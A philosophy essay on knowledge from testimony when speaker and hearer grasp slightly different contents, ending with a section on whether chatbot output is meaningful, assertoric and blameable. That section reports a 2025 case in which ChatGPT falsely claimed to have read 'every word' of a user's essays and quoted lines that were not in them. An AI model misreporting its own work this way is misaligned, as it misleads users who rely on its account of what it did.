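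Peet explains what has gone wrong using an account of coincidence borrowed from Lando. A boy throws a ball that bounces off a piano on one balcony and then off a piano on another, striking a high A on each. His throw caused both notes. But we can explain why the notes were the same only by explaining separately why the ball hit each high A, and nothing connects the two explanations in a way that would account for the match.

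Smith and Jones are in a similar position. Smith is thinking of the man because he sees him on television, and Jones is thinking of him because they see him on the train. Each fact has its own explanation, and it is a coincidence that they are thinking of the same person.

The case is different if Smith says that their friend Charlie has got a promotion. On one common theory of names, the two men are thinking of the same person because their uses of "Charlie" both go back to the occasion when that person was given the name. The nurse and the man on the telephone share Dr Lindqvist's name in the same way. He thinks of her as the surgeon who repaired his mother's hip, but that does not make it a coincidence that he and the nurse have the same doctor in mind.

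#### Matching in the wrong way

Peet adds the fifth condition because of an imagined case in which a demon ensures that what a speaker says and what the hearer takes them to say match in truth value. Bjorn says that Obama is the current president, at a time when this is false. Berit confuses Obama with Trump, so she would have taken Bjorn to be saying something true. The demon prevents this by rewiring her brain so that she takes him to be saying that the Great Barrier Reef is immune to pollution. Both contents are false, and the demon ensured the match, so it isn't luck, but Bjorn and Berit have clearly not communicated.

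Peet doesn't settle what the right sort of way is. He suggests that the match might have to result from people's minds working properly, perhaps with the help of shared norms, or from their abilities, or simply from what normally happens when people talk. Graham's theory of comprehension could supply the details of the first option. The hardest cases for this part of the account are those in which something outside the conversation produces the match.

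The table applies the third and fourth conditions to the main examples. In every case, what the speaker means and what the hearer believes are both true.

| Case | Could the truth values easily have differed? | Is the match a coincidence? | Can the hearer gain knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stockbroker, first version | Yes, if someone else had been on television | Yes | No |
| The stockbroker, second version | No | Yes | No |
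| Winston in room 101 | Yes, if Alex had given the name to another patient | Yes | No |
| Matt and Sally, no food in the house | Yes, since Tom usually has food | Not entirely | No |
| Michael Jordan's height | No | No, his height explains both | Yes |
| The beer, with Molly | No | No | Yes |
| The beer, without Molly | Yes | Not entirely | No |
| France and Poland | Yes, with a similar sentence | Arguably not | No |

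The man on the telephone does badly on this test because the new patient came from a ward where most people, but not all, had caught the flu. The patient could easily have escaped it, so the man's belief is justified and true but probably not knowledge. If the hospital had been moving only patients who had already had the flu onto the ward, the man could not easily have been wrong, and on Peet's account he might know that everyone there has had it. Neither he nor the nurse would need to be aware of the policy.

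### Not knowing what the speaker said

Peet claims that a hearer can gain knowledge through testimony without knowing what the speaker said. This conflicts with the natural thought that "She told me" is part of the hearer's reason for believing something, and that the hearer must therefore know that she did.

In his main example, a scientist has secretly put a chip in the brain of a car enthusiast. It switches on whenever she is near a fuel-efficient car and selects one of two settings at random. On the first setting, it does nothing. On the second, it makes her say "That is a fuel-efficient car" unless she says it intentionally. One day she is out with a friend and sees a fuel-efficient car. She hesitates, because he may not be interested in cars, but decides on a whim to mention it. The chip is on the second setting, so it would have made her say the same words even if she had decided not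 to speak.

Her friend believes her, and his belief about the car is safe, because the chip never makes her say this about a car that isn't fuel-efficient. But his belief that she *meant* to say so is not safe, because she nearly decided not to speak, and the chip would then have produced the same words without his noticing. Peet assumes that a person says something, in the relevant sense, only if she means to. If so, the friend knows that the car is fuel-efficient without knowing that she said it was.

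Some philosophers would say that he does know what she meant, because the chip did nothing this time. Peet therefore changes the story so that the chip has produced most of her remarks about cars that afternoon. Although her friend has been right about every car, he has repeatedly been wrong about what she meant, and this time he is right about her meaning by luck.

It is also doubtful that words produced by the chip are testimony. Peet replies that the speaker's actual remark was intentional, and that her friend relied on that remark. The friend was lucky that his belief was based on testimony, but not that it was true.

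In a second example, which involves no chip, a detective is standing over the body of Frank, the latest victim in a series of murders. She phones a colleague and says, "The murderer is clearly insane." She could mean Frank's murderer or the murderer they have been investigating, and both of them know these are the same person. Her colleague correctly takes her to mean the second, but for all he knows she meant the first. It seems absurd to deny that he has learned from her that the murderer is insane.

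These examples remove one reason for thinking that a near match isn't enough for knowledge. A hearer who gets the content slightly wrong doesn't know exactly what the speaker said, but if Peet is right, this alone doesn't prevent him from gaining knowledge. Neither example involves a mismatch, though, so they don't show that a near match is enough.

### Knowledge from false testimony

Although Goldberg insists on identical contents, he argued in 2001 that hearers can gain knowledge even from false testimony. A speaker can be wrong about what she says and still reliably lead a hearer to a true belief.

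Suppose a host counts milk as fresh for three days, while her guest counts it as fresh for ten. She misremembers when she bought the milk and tells him there is fresh milk in the fridge. It is five days old, so by her standard she has said something false. Her guest believes that there is milk no more than ten days old, and he is right. He also couldn't easily have been wrong, because her housemate throws away any week-old milk, and the host never says there is milk without seeing a carton. The guest seems to know that there is milk he can use.

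This is a problem for Peet's second condition, because what the host said is false and what the guest believes is true. Peet reached that condition by asking how communication could make a hearer's belief false, lucky or deviant, but communication has done none of these here. The guest is right because what he believes differs from what the host said, and he would have believed something false if he had understood her perfectly.

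Peet could deny that the guest's knowledge is testimonial, but the guest formed his belief in the usual way, by accepting what he took the host to have asserted. It would be better to change the second condition so that the hearer's content must be true whenever the speaker's is, but may also be true when the speaker's is false. The guest would then satisfy it, since milk that is fresh by the host's standard is always fresh by his. The third and fourth conditions would need similar changes. The theory would no longer treat the speaker and hearer alike, but they have different roles in testimony anyway.

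### Reliance or only reliability

Peet's account convincingly explains how hearers can avoid luck, but Goldberg can accept most of it and still keep the reliance objection. Goldberg thinks a hearer whose content differs from the speaker's may have a reliable true belief, but doesn't get it by relying on the speaker's word. Peet is willing to accept this. His recovery problem concerns beliefs people form while trying to take someone's word for something, whether or not those beliefs are strictly testimonial. He later adds that much of what people call testimonial knowledge may only come close to what Goldberg means by knowledge through testimony.

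Sam's belief about the beer illustrates the difference. If a friend doubts that the beer is all gone, Sam will say that Marie told him. But Marie knows only about the beer she and Sam bought, so she can't support his belief. Molly can support it, but Sam doesn't know that he depends on her.

Peet partly answers this by noting that Sam asked about all the beer at the party, and his question may help determine what Marie's reply meant. If so, she did tell him that there was no beer left, although she didn't intend to. But she is then in a position like that of Gus, who told the parents that there were no nuts in his brownies. Sam could hold her to her words, but she had no grounds for the claim they expressed.

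The man on the telephone is in a similar position if the hospital moves only recovered patients onto the ward. His belief is safe, but at least in the new patient's case, it is safe because of the admissions policy. The nurse's test results give her no information about that patient.

Emily's belief about Michael Jordan is different, because Branden knows that Jordan is far taller than 1.8 metres. Whatever grounds he has therefore also support what Emily believes. If someone challenges her, she can refer them to him, and it would be pedantic of him to reply that he had a slightly different height in mind. Likewise, the host who bought her milk this morning has grounds that are good enough for all her guests' standards of freshness.

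Peet's conditions neither guarantee nor exclude reliance on the speaker. Whether the hearer can rely on her depends on why his belief is safe. If it is safe because she has good grounds that also support what he believes, he can rely on her despite the mismatch. If it is safe because of someone else, such as Molly, he may still gain knowledge, but he would be wrong to give the speaker all the credit.

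## Believing what one poorly understands

Emily has a clear idea of what she believes about Michael Jordan's height, although it differs slightly from what Branden told her. A hearer can also have the opposite problem and believe what she was told while understanding it poorly. Suppose a woman hears a physicist say on the radio that neutrinos have mass, and repeats this at dinner. She knows that neutrinos are tiny particles and almost nothing else about them. If a guest asked what difference their mass makes, she could not answer.

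If deferring to physicists is enough to give the radio listener their concepts, she believes exactly what the physicist said. She can then rely on him in Goldberg's full sense and refer her guests to him if they doubt her. Under the same-content condition, she is in a better position than Emily, even though Emily understands her own belief and the listener hardly understands hers.

### The liberal view

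Pollock (2021), in *Linguistic Understanding and Testimonial Warrant*, discusses what she calls the Liberal View. It says that a hearer who grasps the content a speaker expresses can come to know it, however poorly she understands it, if she meets the other conditions for knowledge, such as having a reliable speaker. The view looks most promising if people share a public language, because a hearer then gets the right content just by taking a word like "neutrino" as physicists use it. Pollock notes elsewhere that some epistemologists describe testimony as "thin", meaning that people need not understand its content.

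The view is attractive because, if it were false, laypeople could learn very little science from scientists. People also often accept a sentence before they come to understand it. A child may hear that whales are mammals before she has much idea what a mammal is, and the remark gives her a reason to find out.

Poor understanding is different from failing to know what a word means. *The rational roles of experiences of utterance meanings* (Brogaard 2024) describes Dean Pettit's case of a traveller in Berlin who asks an elderly man what "Krankenschwester" means. He says "nurse", which is correct, but he is senile and gives that answer to every question. Pettit concludes that the traveller understands the word without knowing what it means, since she now uses it correctly. Whether or not he is right, she has an ability the radio listener lacks. If a receptionist tells her that the Krankenschwester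 is in the next room, and she finds only a plumber there, she will doubt the receptionist.

In another of Pettit's cases, neuroscientists trick a man into thinking they have scrambled his understanding of words like "juice" and "mud". When Lucy asks him for juice, it seems to him that she wants juice, but he decides she must want something else. Pettit says the man still understands the word. But suppose Lucy had told him there was juice in the fridge. He might have accepted that she was right, whatever she meant, and finding only milk there would not have changed his mind. He has the traveller's ability but doesn't trust it, so it can't help him notice a mistake.

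### Pollock's argument from defeaters

Pollock argues that poor understanding makes it harder to recognise evidence for and against what one has heard. Her argument can be set out as follows:

1. A hearer gains knowledge through testimony only if she has no undefeated defeaters for her belief.
2. The absence of defeaters supports her claim to knowledge only if she could recognise one.
3. To recognise evidence against a content, she needs some idea of what follows from it and what would make it unlikely.
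4. A hearer who understands the content poorly lacks this.
5. So she meets the no-defeaters condition only trivially, and her belief has too little warrant to be knowledge.

Pollock thinks people often understand testimony this poorly, and concludes that they gain far less knowledge from it than the liberal view implies.

The radio listener, who believes that neutrinos have mass, could fail to recognize evidence for or against this belief. According to physics, nothing with mass travels at the speed of light, so a measurement of neutrinos travelling at exactly that speed would be evidence against it. She could read about such a measurement and see no connection. She could also read that neutrinos of one type turn into another type in flight, which physicists regard as evidence that they have mass, and feel no more confident than before.

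The first premise is widely accepted. Non-reductionists accept it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes it in its statement of reductionism too. But "defeater" may mean only the doubts and contrary beliefs that a hearer actually has, or it may also include evidence she has met and ought to have taken into account. In the narrower sense, she can have no defeaters just because she fails to see the point of what she reads. In the wider sense, the speed measurement would defeat her belief without her noticing. If nobody has made such a measurement, though, she has no defeater even in the wider sense, for the same reason a physicist has none. Pollock therefore needs the second premise on either reading.

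That premise has some intuitive support, since a silent smoke alarm is reassuring only if it has a battery. But a reliabilist could reply that a house without a working alarm may still be very unlikely to catch fire, and that the listener's belief may likewise be very unlikely to be false. If physicists on this programme mention only well-established results, what she believes on their word will nearly always be true. Her poor understanding even protects her from misleading evidence, since she will miss a bad argument against the physicist's claim as easily as a good one. An ability to recognise defeaters surely improves a hearer's position, but it is less clear that every hearer needs it to know.

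The premise also becomes too demanding if it requires hearers to catch mistakes as they listen. Grodniewicz argues in *Effective filtering* that the checks people make during or just after comprehension do not stop a particular hearer on a particular occasion from believing false testimony. If he is right, hearers who understand a remark perfectly also fail to meet this requirement. Pollock's argument is more plausible if it concerns evidence that turns up later. A physicist who accepted a colleague's claim may later read an article that makes her doubt it, whereas the radio listener could read the same article and keep believing.

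The third premise seems right for evidence about neutrinos themselves, but there are other kinds of defeaters. The listener can tell that the physicist is joking, or learn that he has invented results before. She can also notice when another physicist says that neutrinos have no mass, because she recognises the denial of a sentence she has accepted. So she does not trivially meet the no-defeaters condition. She would do so only if she were like someone who accepts a whole speech in a language she doesn't know because a friend says the speaker is honest, and even that person could find out that her friend was lying.

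The argument does not refute the liberal view in general, because a hearer with poor understanding is usually still sensitive to some defeaters. But it shows that her belief lacks a kind of protection that a better-informed hearer's belief has, even if both believe the same thing on the same person's word. How much this matters depends on how reliable the speaker is and whether anyone else will tell the hearer about a mistake.

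### Help from other people

A defender of the liberal view can say that the listener doesn't have to recognise the evidence herself, because physicists do it for her. They check each other's results, and a careless one risks his reputation. The listener benefits from this even if she never catches a mistake.

Young children seem to learn in a similar way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them among the reasons for not demanding too much of hearers. A two-year-old can learn from her father that the animal in the field is a goat, although she can't assess his reliability. Lackey pointed out in 2005 that such children are a problem for non-reductionists as well as reductionists, because a child too young to appreciate reasons is also too young to appreciate defeaters. Goldberg replied in 2008 that a young child is protected partly by the adults around her, who pay attention to what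 people tell her and step in when someone tells her something false.

This is a good answer for the two-year-old, but nobody checks the radio listener's beliefs. Other physicists may keep a false claim off the radio, but once she has heard it, they can correct her only if they know how to reach her and she recognises the correction. If a newspaper prints the headline "Neutrinos have no mass after all", she will probably change her mind. If it reports only a new measurement of their speed, she won't, even though physicists may think the measurement settles the matter. The two-year-old will also see more goats, and children's understanding usually catches up, but the listener may never think about neutrinos again.

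The community therefore helps most with claims that it has tested thoroughly and would publicly withdraw in the same terms. It helps least with a remark made to one person, such as a doctor's comment about an unusual scan. If the doctor later realises that she was wrong, no newspaper will report it, and a patient who barely understood her can't tell from how he feels.

### Borrowed content

The radio listener's problem is a lack of knowledge about neutrinos. A hearer can also understand every word and still not know what the speaker means on this occasion. Suppose someone walks into a room and hears a stranger say, "Jill is ready." He doesn't know who Jill is or what she is ready for, but he might still trust the stranger and intend to believe whatever the stranger meant.

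Pollock considers whether the same-content condition can be saved if the hearer simply intends to think whatever the speaker meant, citing John Hawthorne and Ofra Magidor (2009) and Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2016). The hearer then doesn't have to fill in anything the speaker left unsaid. What she meant determines the content of his belief, so the two match automatically, however different their background beliefs are. If she meant that Jill is ready to parachute out of an aeroplane, that is what he believes.

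This belief has no connection to his other beliefs that he can use, so he doesn't know what follows from it, what would count as evidence for it, or how to act on it. As Pollock puts it, the information is there but he can't extract it. From his own point of view, the belief rules out hardly any possibilities, so it is almost as uninformative as believing that Jill is ready for something. Pollock's argument from defeaters also applies more strongly to this belief than to the radio listener's, because he could watch Jill panic at the door of the aeroplane without connecting this with what he had heard.

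Passing the content on is difficult too. Pollock draws on Graham's idea that someone who testifies offers information she thinks is relevant to her audience. If a hearer can't tell what he believes, he can't judge who would want to know it. He could repeat the words to Jill's mother, but he would be doing so without knowing what they mean, and she might take them to mean something quite different.

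Pollock's point needs a small qualification, because a hearer can draw some inferences from borrowed contents. If the speaker adds, "If Jill is ready, the plane will leave," the hearer can conclude that the plane will leave. But this inference is valid only if "ready" means the same both times, and the hearer can't check that because he doesn't know what it meant the first time.

Hawthorne and Magidor criticize Robert Stalnaker's theory of conversation, on which speakers and hearers rely on shared presuppositions. Almotahari and Glick defend the theory in *Context, Content, and Epistemic Transparency*, arguing that presupposing is a transparent attitude, roughly one that people can tell they have. If so, a hearer could hardly presuppose a borrowed content in the rest of a conversation, since he can't tell what he would be presupposing.

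In practice, few people stop at borrowing. Pollock notes in passing that the hearer will often form an ordinary interpretation as well, and reason and act on that instead. If he guesses that Jill is ready to go to lunch, he will look for his coat. He then has an exact belief, which satisfies the same-content condition but doesn't affect what he does, and an inexact one that guides his actions.

### Believing that a sentence is true

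Perhaps these hearers believe only that the speaker's sentence is true, and do not believe what he said. The radio listener would then have a belief about the English words "Neutrinos have mass", but none about neutrinos.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber developed a view of this kind to explain how people can sincerely hold religious and scientific beliefs that they only half understand. On his account, such a person has an ordinary belief that a representation is true, usually because it comes from someone she trusts. But the representation is incomplete, because she has not settled on one way of understanding it. He therefore distinguishes her attitude towards it from ordinary beliefs, such as those she forms by seeing a cup on the table.

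In his reply, *Can We Believe What We Do Not Understand?* (1997), François Recanati agrees that the person has an ordinary belief that the representation is true, but denies that the representation's content is incomplete. Suppose a teacher tells a pupil who has never come across the word "synecdoche" that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches. For Recanati, the pupil thinks of synecdoches as whatever his teacher calls by that name. This gives his thought the same definite content as the teacher's, even though he can't tell what that content is, and his attitude towards it can be plain belief.

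The pupil meets the same-content condition on Recanati's view but not on Sperber's, because on Sperber's view there is no one content that the pupil has accepted. The liberal view would then not apply to him. The cases may differ, however. A pupil who knows that his teacher has a particular figure of speech in mind is deferring to a definite meaning. Someone who repeats an obscure religious formula may have no definite meaning to defer to, since the priest who taught it to her may defer to others in turn, and perhaps nobody has settled what it means.

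Either way, the pupil has gained a sentence worth remembering, even if he only half understands it and cannot use it yet. If he learns next year that a synecdoche is a figure of speech that names a part for the whole, as when a captain calls for "all hands", he can work out something about Cicero without asking his teacher again. Recanati can describe this as coming to understand an old belief, and Sperber can describe it as completing a representation that the pupil had already accepted.

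Someone could also argue that the pupil learns whatever he can work out by assuming that his teacher spoke the truth. Kirk-Giannini, in *Do Not Diagonalize*, describes a natural and influential picture of this sort for hearers who aren't sure what a context-sensitive word stands for, although he opposes it as a theory of what speakers assert. Applied to the pupil, it implies that he learns that Cicero's prose is full of something his teacher calls "synecdoches". He can understand this modest claim and may well know it to be true.

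Retreating to a belief about the sentence doesn't avoid Pollock's argument, however. Anything that counts against neutrinos having mass also counts against the truth of the sentence "Neutrinos have mass", and the radio listener will miss it just as easily. Moreover, if she believes only something about a sentence, she has not accepted what the physicist asserted, because he was talking about particles, not English.

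### A near grasp or a dim one

Two campers, Ruth and Idris, have parked their vans on a quay. The harbour master tells them that there will be a spring tide that night. During a spring tide, which happens near the new moon and the full moon, the sea rises higher and falls lower than usual.

Ruth knows only that a spring tide is some kind of tide. She means by the phrase whatever harbour masters mean, so she has a dim grasp of exactly what the speaker said. Idris grew up in a family that called any tide a spring tide if it flooded the quay, and he would keep using the phrase that way even if a sailor corrected him. He therefore has a clear grasp of a similar but different content. One content can be true while the other is false, because high air pressure may keep a spring tide below the edge of the quay, and a storm can flood the quay at other times.

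Suppose the harbour master makes this announcement on 1,000 evenings and is right on 980 of them. The quay floods on 931 of those 980 evenings. On the other 20, he has misread his tables, and storms flood the quay on two of them.

| | Ruth, dim grasp of the exact content | Idris, clear grasp of a nearby content |
|---|---|---|
| Evenings on which the belief is true | 980 | 933 |
| Evenings on which the van is moved out of the way of a flood | 0 of 933, unless she asks what to do | 933 of 933 |
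| False beliefs that a dry quay would reveal | 0 of 20 | 67 of 67 |

Ruth's belief is more likely to be true, because she is right whenever the harbour master is. Her advantage is small here, but if the quay flooded at only half of spring tides, Idris would be right on just 492 evenings. Idris is much better able to act on the announcement. He moves his van, although on 67 evenings he does not need to. Ruth does not know that the announcement concerns her van, and will lose it on most evenings unless someone warns her.

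Idris can also tell more easily than Ruth that his belief is false. If the quay is still dry after high water, he sees at once that he was wrong, whereas Ruth has no reason to connect the dry quay with what she heard. But Idris can easily misjudge why he was wrong. If he concludes that the harbour master made a mistake, he will be right on only 18 of the 67 evenings, and he may stop trusting a man who is right 98% of the time. On the other 49 evenings, the spring tide came as announced, and Idris had misunderstood the announcement.

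Ruth can also probably tell that she doesn't understand the announcement, so she can ask the harbour master whether she should move her van. Asking takes a few seconds and removes most of the practical difference between her and Idris. Idris has no reason to ask, because the announcement makes perfect sense to him. Ruth would also do better at passing the announcement on to a sailor, who would understand her words as the harbour master meant them. If Idris told the sailor in his own words that the quay was going to flood, the sailor would learn less about the tide.

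The same-content condition favours Ruth. It rules out Idris's gaining knowledge through testimony, however rarely what he believes and what the harbour master said differ in truth. Pollock's argument counts against Ruth. Someone who accepted both would have to say that neither camper learns anything about the tide from the harbour master, which is hard to believe when he is right and the quay floods. It is more plausible that each has learned something. Ruth can tell others what he announced and vouch for it on his authority. Idris has learned what he needed to know about the quay, and if the harbour master has watched it flood at spring tides for years, the harbour master has good grounds for what Idris believes as well as for what he himself said.

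## Whether an AI's statements can be relied on as testimony

Suppose the hospital replaces its telephone line with a chatbot, a program that generates replies to typed questions. The man asks whether he can visit his mother, and the chatbot generates the reply "Everyone on the ward has had the flu this week." He believes it. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text will continue.

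When the nurse said this, one could ask whether the man was relying on her even though he had a slightly different content in mind. One can ask the same about the chatbot only if its sentence has a content that what he has in mind could match or fail to match. It also matters whether anything or anyone asserts the sentence, and whether anyone is responsible for it. These are separate issues, since a sentence in a novel has a meaning although nobody asserts it, and a railway company may be responsible for a misprint in its timetable that nobody meant to assert.

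### Whether the words mean anything

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) starts from a contrast adapted from Hilary Putnam. Some ants crawling through sand happen to trace what looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. He has just read it in a short article and has read nothing else about Peano. The sentence is false, because Gödel proved the theorem.

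The ants' pattern isn't about anyone, whereas Luke has said something false about Peano. Yet Luke's only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. As on Kripke's account of names, what connects Luke's word to Peano is the chain of earlier uses. Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models as follows:

1. A word can refer to something because of its history in a community, even if the person using it has no experience of that thing and no substantial true beliefs about it.
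2. The texts used to train language models consist of words with such histories.
3. So a model's lack of experience doesn't prevent its words from referring.
4. If the model also counts as part of the community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano.

They think appearances suggest that models are part of the community, because chatbots take part in conversations in ordinary ways, but they don't claim to have shown this. If they are right, "flu" on the man's screen means influenza, however the system represents illnesses internally. His belief would then differ from the chatbot's sentence just as it differed from the nurse's statement.

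The main objection is that borrowing a word requires intending to use it as others do. Kripke pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is no longer using it to talk about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that this intention can't be very sophisticated, since children use names successfully without thinking about linguistic communities. They leave open whether a language model could have it.

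Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that what a language model produces cannot mean anything. They think a speaker's intentions help to determine what a word means on a given occasion. In one of their examples, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see what the object is and naturally takes her to mean the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false, which suggests that her intention settled which kind of bat she was talking about.

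Hattiangadi and Schoubye then argue that nothing in a language model could do this job. The model divides text into short chunks and represents each as a vector, or list of numbers. They say that "bat" has the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. Training rewards the model only for predicting the next chunk. They conclude that its output has only "ersatz" meaning, which readers give it by pretending that a competent speaker produced it.

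The point about vectors is true only of the model's first step. Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that current models then use the surrounding words to compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word. "Racket" near "tennis" and "serve" therefore gets a different vector from "racket" meaning a noise. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that separating two patterns of use is not the same as intending to talk about sports equipment. But they would need a further argument, because the model does distinguish the two uses.

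Stone and Stojnić describe the dispute as a choice between three claims that can't all be true:

1. Chatbot output is meaningful.
2. Output is meaningful only if whatever produces it has communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that chatbots' output is meaningful. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that chatbots do have intentions. They defend what they call the Whole Hog Thesis in a 2025 work quoted by Stone and Stojnić. According to this thesis, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT has beliefs and desires and makes assertions as people do. Stone and Stojnić object that the thesis doesn't explain what a communicative intention would be if ChatGPT had one. They hold instead that meaning doesn't require such intentions, even in people.

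For example, someone who intends to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat", and "bat" is the word she has used. In another example, a doctor looks at his watch, which has stopped, points at a room and tells a nurse that the patient there should have her medication in two hours. He doesn't know that the patients have swapped rooms. If the nurse gives the wrong patient the medication at the wrong time, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions.

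These cases show that words can mean something their speaker didn't intend, but not that words can have meaning without any intentions, since the doctor did intend to give an instruction in English. To fill this gap, Stone and Stojnić propose that a word's identity depends on the stored item that produced it and on how that item descends from earlier uses. They also point out that people who complain about a chatbot's false claims already treat its sentences as meaningful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that such claims are false only on their ersatz meaning.

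Cappelen and Dever defended a different form of externalism in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). As Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe it, a system's word can refer to the main causal source of the information the system received with that word in training. They object that if most of the training text containing "Muhammad" is about a famous boxer, a chatbot telling another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. This is a good reason to deny that training alone determines reference. In human conversation, too, the history of a common name is not enough to determine which person someone is talking about.

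If chatbot output has only ersatz meaning, the man's belief can't match what the chatbot asserted, even approximately. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that the output would then not be testimony, but they think people can still learn from it. They recommend interpreting it in whichever way is likely to give the reader the most knowledge. On the externalist view, by contrast, the man can misunderstand the sentence on his screen. That view seems closer to how people use chatbots, since someone who took a chatbot's "billion" in the older British sense would normally conclude that he had misread it.

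### Whether anything asserts them

Producing meaningful words is not enough to make an assertion. Cappelen and Dever sort theories of assertion into four kinds, which define it by the norms that govern it, its effects, its causes or the commitments it creates. A chatbot could easily qualify if an assertion only had to produce beliefs in an audience. It would be harder for it to qualify if an assertion had to be caused by a belief or had to commit its speaker to something.

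*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) reviews several arguments that chatbots can't assert anything. One comes from Bernard Williams, who thought that only someone who could decide to speak insincerely can assert anything sincerely. Mallory accepts that chatbot output is literally meaningless, but thinks users are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who speaks, so they aren't deluded. People can learn about the real world from such games. For example, someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and learns where Crotone is.

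This explains how a person can talk to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, without believing that anyone is there. But a fictional speaker has no evidence of her own, so the man's sister would not be satisfied if he referred her to a fictional character such as Sherlock Holmes. Mallory accepts that whether a user should trust a chatbot depends on the particular system, including its design and training data. The make-believe therefore helps the user interpret the output but doesn't support believing it.

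Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, propose that to assert, an entity must produce output whose function is to describe how things are, and the people it interacts with must be able to sanction it. Language models with only their initial training fail the first requirement. Developers often train models further to give correct answers, and those models may meet it. But Butlin and Viebahn think these models still can't be sanctioned, and so don't assert.

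Developers retrain a model when users complain about it, but this is more like adjusting a faulty thermometer than holding someone to her word. If a friend lies to someone and he stops confiding in her, she loses something that matters to her, but it is hard to say what a model loses when its developers change it.

Others look for a middle category. In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020), Freiman and Miller call the verbal output of machines quasi-assertion and list four ways it differs from human assertion: it isn't playful or imaginative, it follows a script within a narrow context, its errors are of different kinds, and it doesn't come from a being with moral worth. Chatbots can now discuss almost anything, which makes the point about scripts out of date, and they can write passable jokes, which weakens the point about playfulness. The differences in error and moral worth remain relevant.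 *Chatting with Bots* (2024) proposes another middle category, proto-assertion. In *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili argues that artificial utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, which would explain why people have conflicting intuitions about them.

Whether a chatbot's statements count as testimony may not matter much to someone deciding whether to believe them. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses the suggestion that the attitudes behind an assertion make no difference to how its audience gains knowledge from it. An airport announcement seems just as informative when a computer makes it as when an employee does. Elizabeth Fricker agrees, although she calls automated announcements "fake testimony". In a passage that Freiman and Miller quote, she says that a traveller who discovers that no person is speaking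 still has the same basis for believing the departure times, because the announcement still relays what is known.

Her explanation applies to only some chatbots. Airport staff know when the planes leave, and engineers have built a system to pass this on. The chatbot's sentence about the flu may also pass on what somebody knows, depending on how the chatbot produced it.

### Authority, buck-passing and blame

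Goldberg's three marks of relying on a speaker's word are the speaker's privileged position, the hearer's right to refer challenges to her, and his right to blame her. The table compares the chatbot with the nurse, a thermometer and a railway company's timetable.

| | Nurse | Thermometer | Company timetable | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What settles the meaning | Her language and what she has in mind | The scale its maker chose | The language and the staff who wrote it | Probably the public language; no designer chose the sentence |
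| What supports the output | The test results she has read | A physical response to heat | The company's plans for its trains | A reliable record in some cases, and only patterns in text in others |
| Who can defend a belief based on it | The nurse | Someone who has tested the instrument | The company's staff | The author of a source behind the reply, or someone who has checked it |
| Who can be blamed | The nurse | The maker, or someone who damaged it | The company | The developer, or the organisation that offers the chatbot |

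A chatbot may or may not have something like a privileged position. Suppose the hospital's software looks up the ward's test results and the language model puts them into a sentence. The people who carried out the tests then have good grounds for what the sentence means. But messages about hospital wards in winter often mention flu, so the model might also produce the same sentence without any test results, and the man couldn't tell the difference from the words alone.

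A user cannot reliably find out what a chatbot has done by asking it. Stone and Stojnić discuss a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines that were not in her essay. It had not retrieved the texts. People usually know whether they have just read something, so a reader who treats such a reply as a person's report will give it far too much weight.

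In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) investigated where language models' statements about their own minds come from. The study compared two model families, Pythia and OLMo 2, at 66 stages of initial training, plus three later stages of OLMo 2. It examined about 90,000 generated continuations and four collections of training text. The stock wording models use to deny having minds was almost absent from the huge body of text used in initial training but common in the small set of example dialogues used later. Such a denial may be true, but its wording seems to come from those dialogues rather than from anything like self-observation. Šekrst argues that models' statements about their own minds are evidence for what they report only if, roughly, the words refer to the state in question and that state helps cause them.

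*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) criticizes people for treating AI systems as informants about facts but dismissing whatever they output about their inner states. The difference has some basis. Many of the people who wrote the training text knew the facts they were writing about, so a model can pass on some of what they knew. None of them could have observed the inner states of a model that didn't yet exist. This justifies caution about a model's self-descriptions, though it doesn't show they are all false.

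Buck-passing raises a similar problem. If the man's sister doubts him, he can show her the chatbot, and she can type "How do you know?" She will probably get a fluent answer about test results, whether or not its original statement was based on any. If the reply links to the ward's records, she can consult those instead. But then the staff who wrote the records support his belief, and the chatbot has only directed him to what they wrote. He also has to hope that it summarised the records accurately, since a paraphrase can change the content, as a person repeating a story can.

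Blame is harder to assign. Chatbots often output apologies, but in *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz give reasons to think that chatbots are not the kind of agents that can apologise. Sparrow et al. (2025) report in *The Testimony Gap* that most critics who have considered the matter conclude that a human being must always be responsible for what machines do. One proposal is that a chatbot speaks as a proxy for its owner, much as a press officer speaks for a company. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* questions whether this closes the responsibility gap, because people who make commitments in speech make them to the particular people they are talking to.

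The proxy proposal works well for a timetable, because staff chose the information it gives passengers. It also works if a hospital employee reads the chatbot's sentence, checks it against the records and posts it on the hospital's website. But nobody at the hospital had seen the reply on the man's screen. If the reply is false, he may reasonably complain that the hospital offered an unreliable service, and the hospital may owe him an apology. The hospital is then answerable for his belief even though it had no grounds for that belief, as Gus was after he announced that there were no nuts in his brownies.

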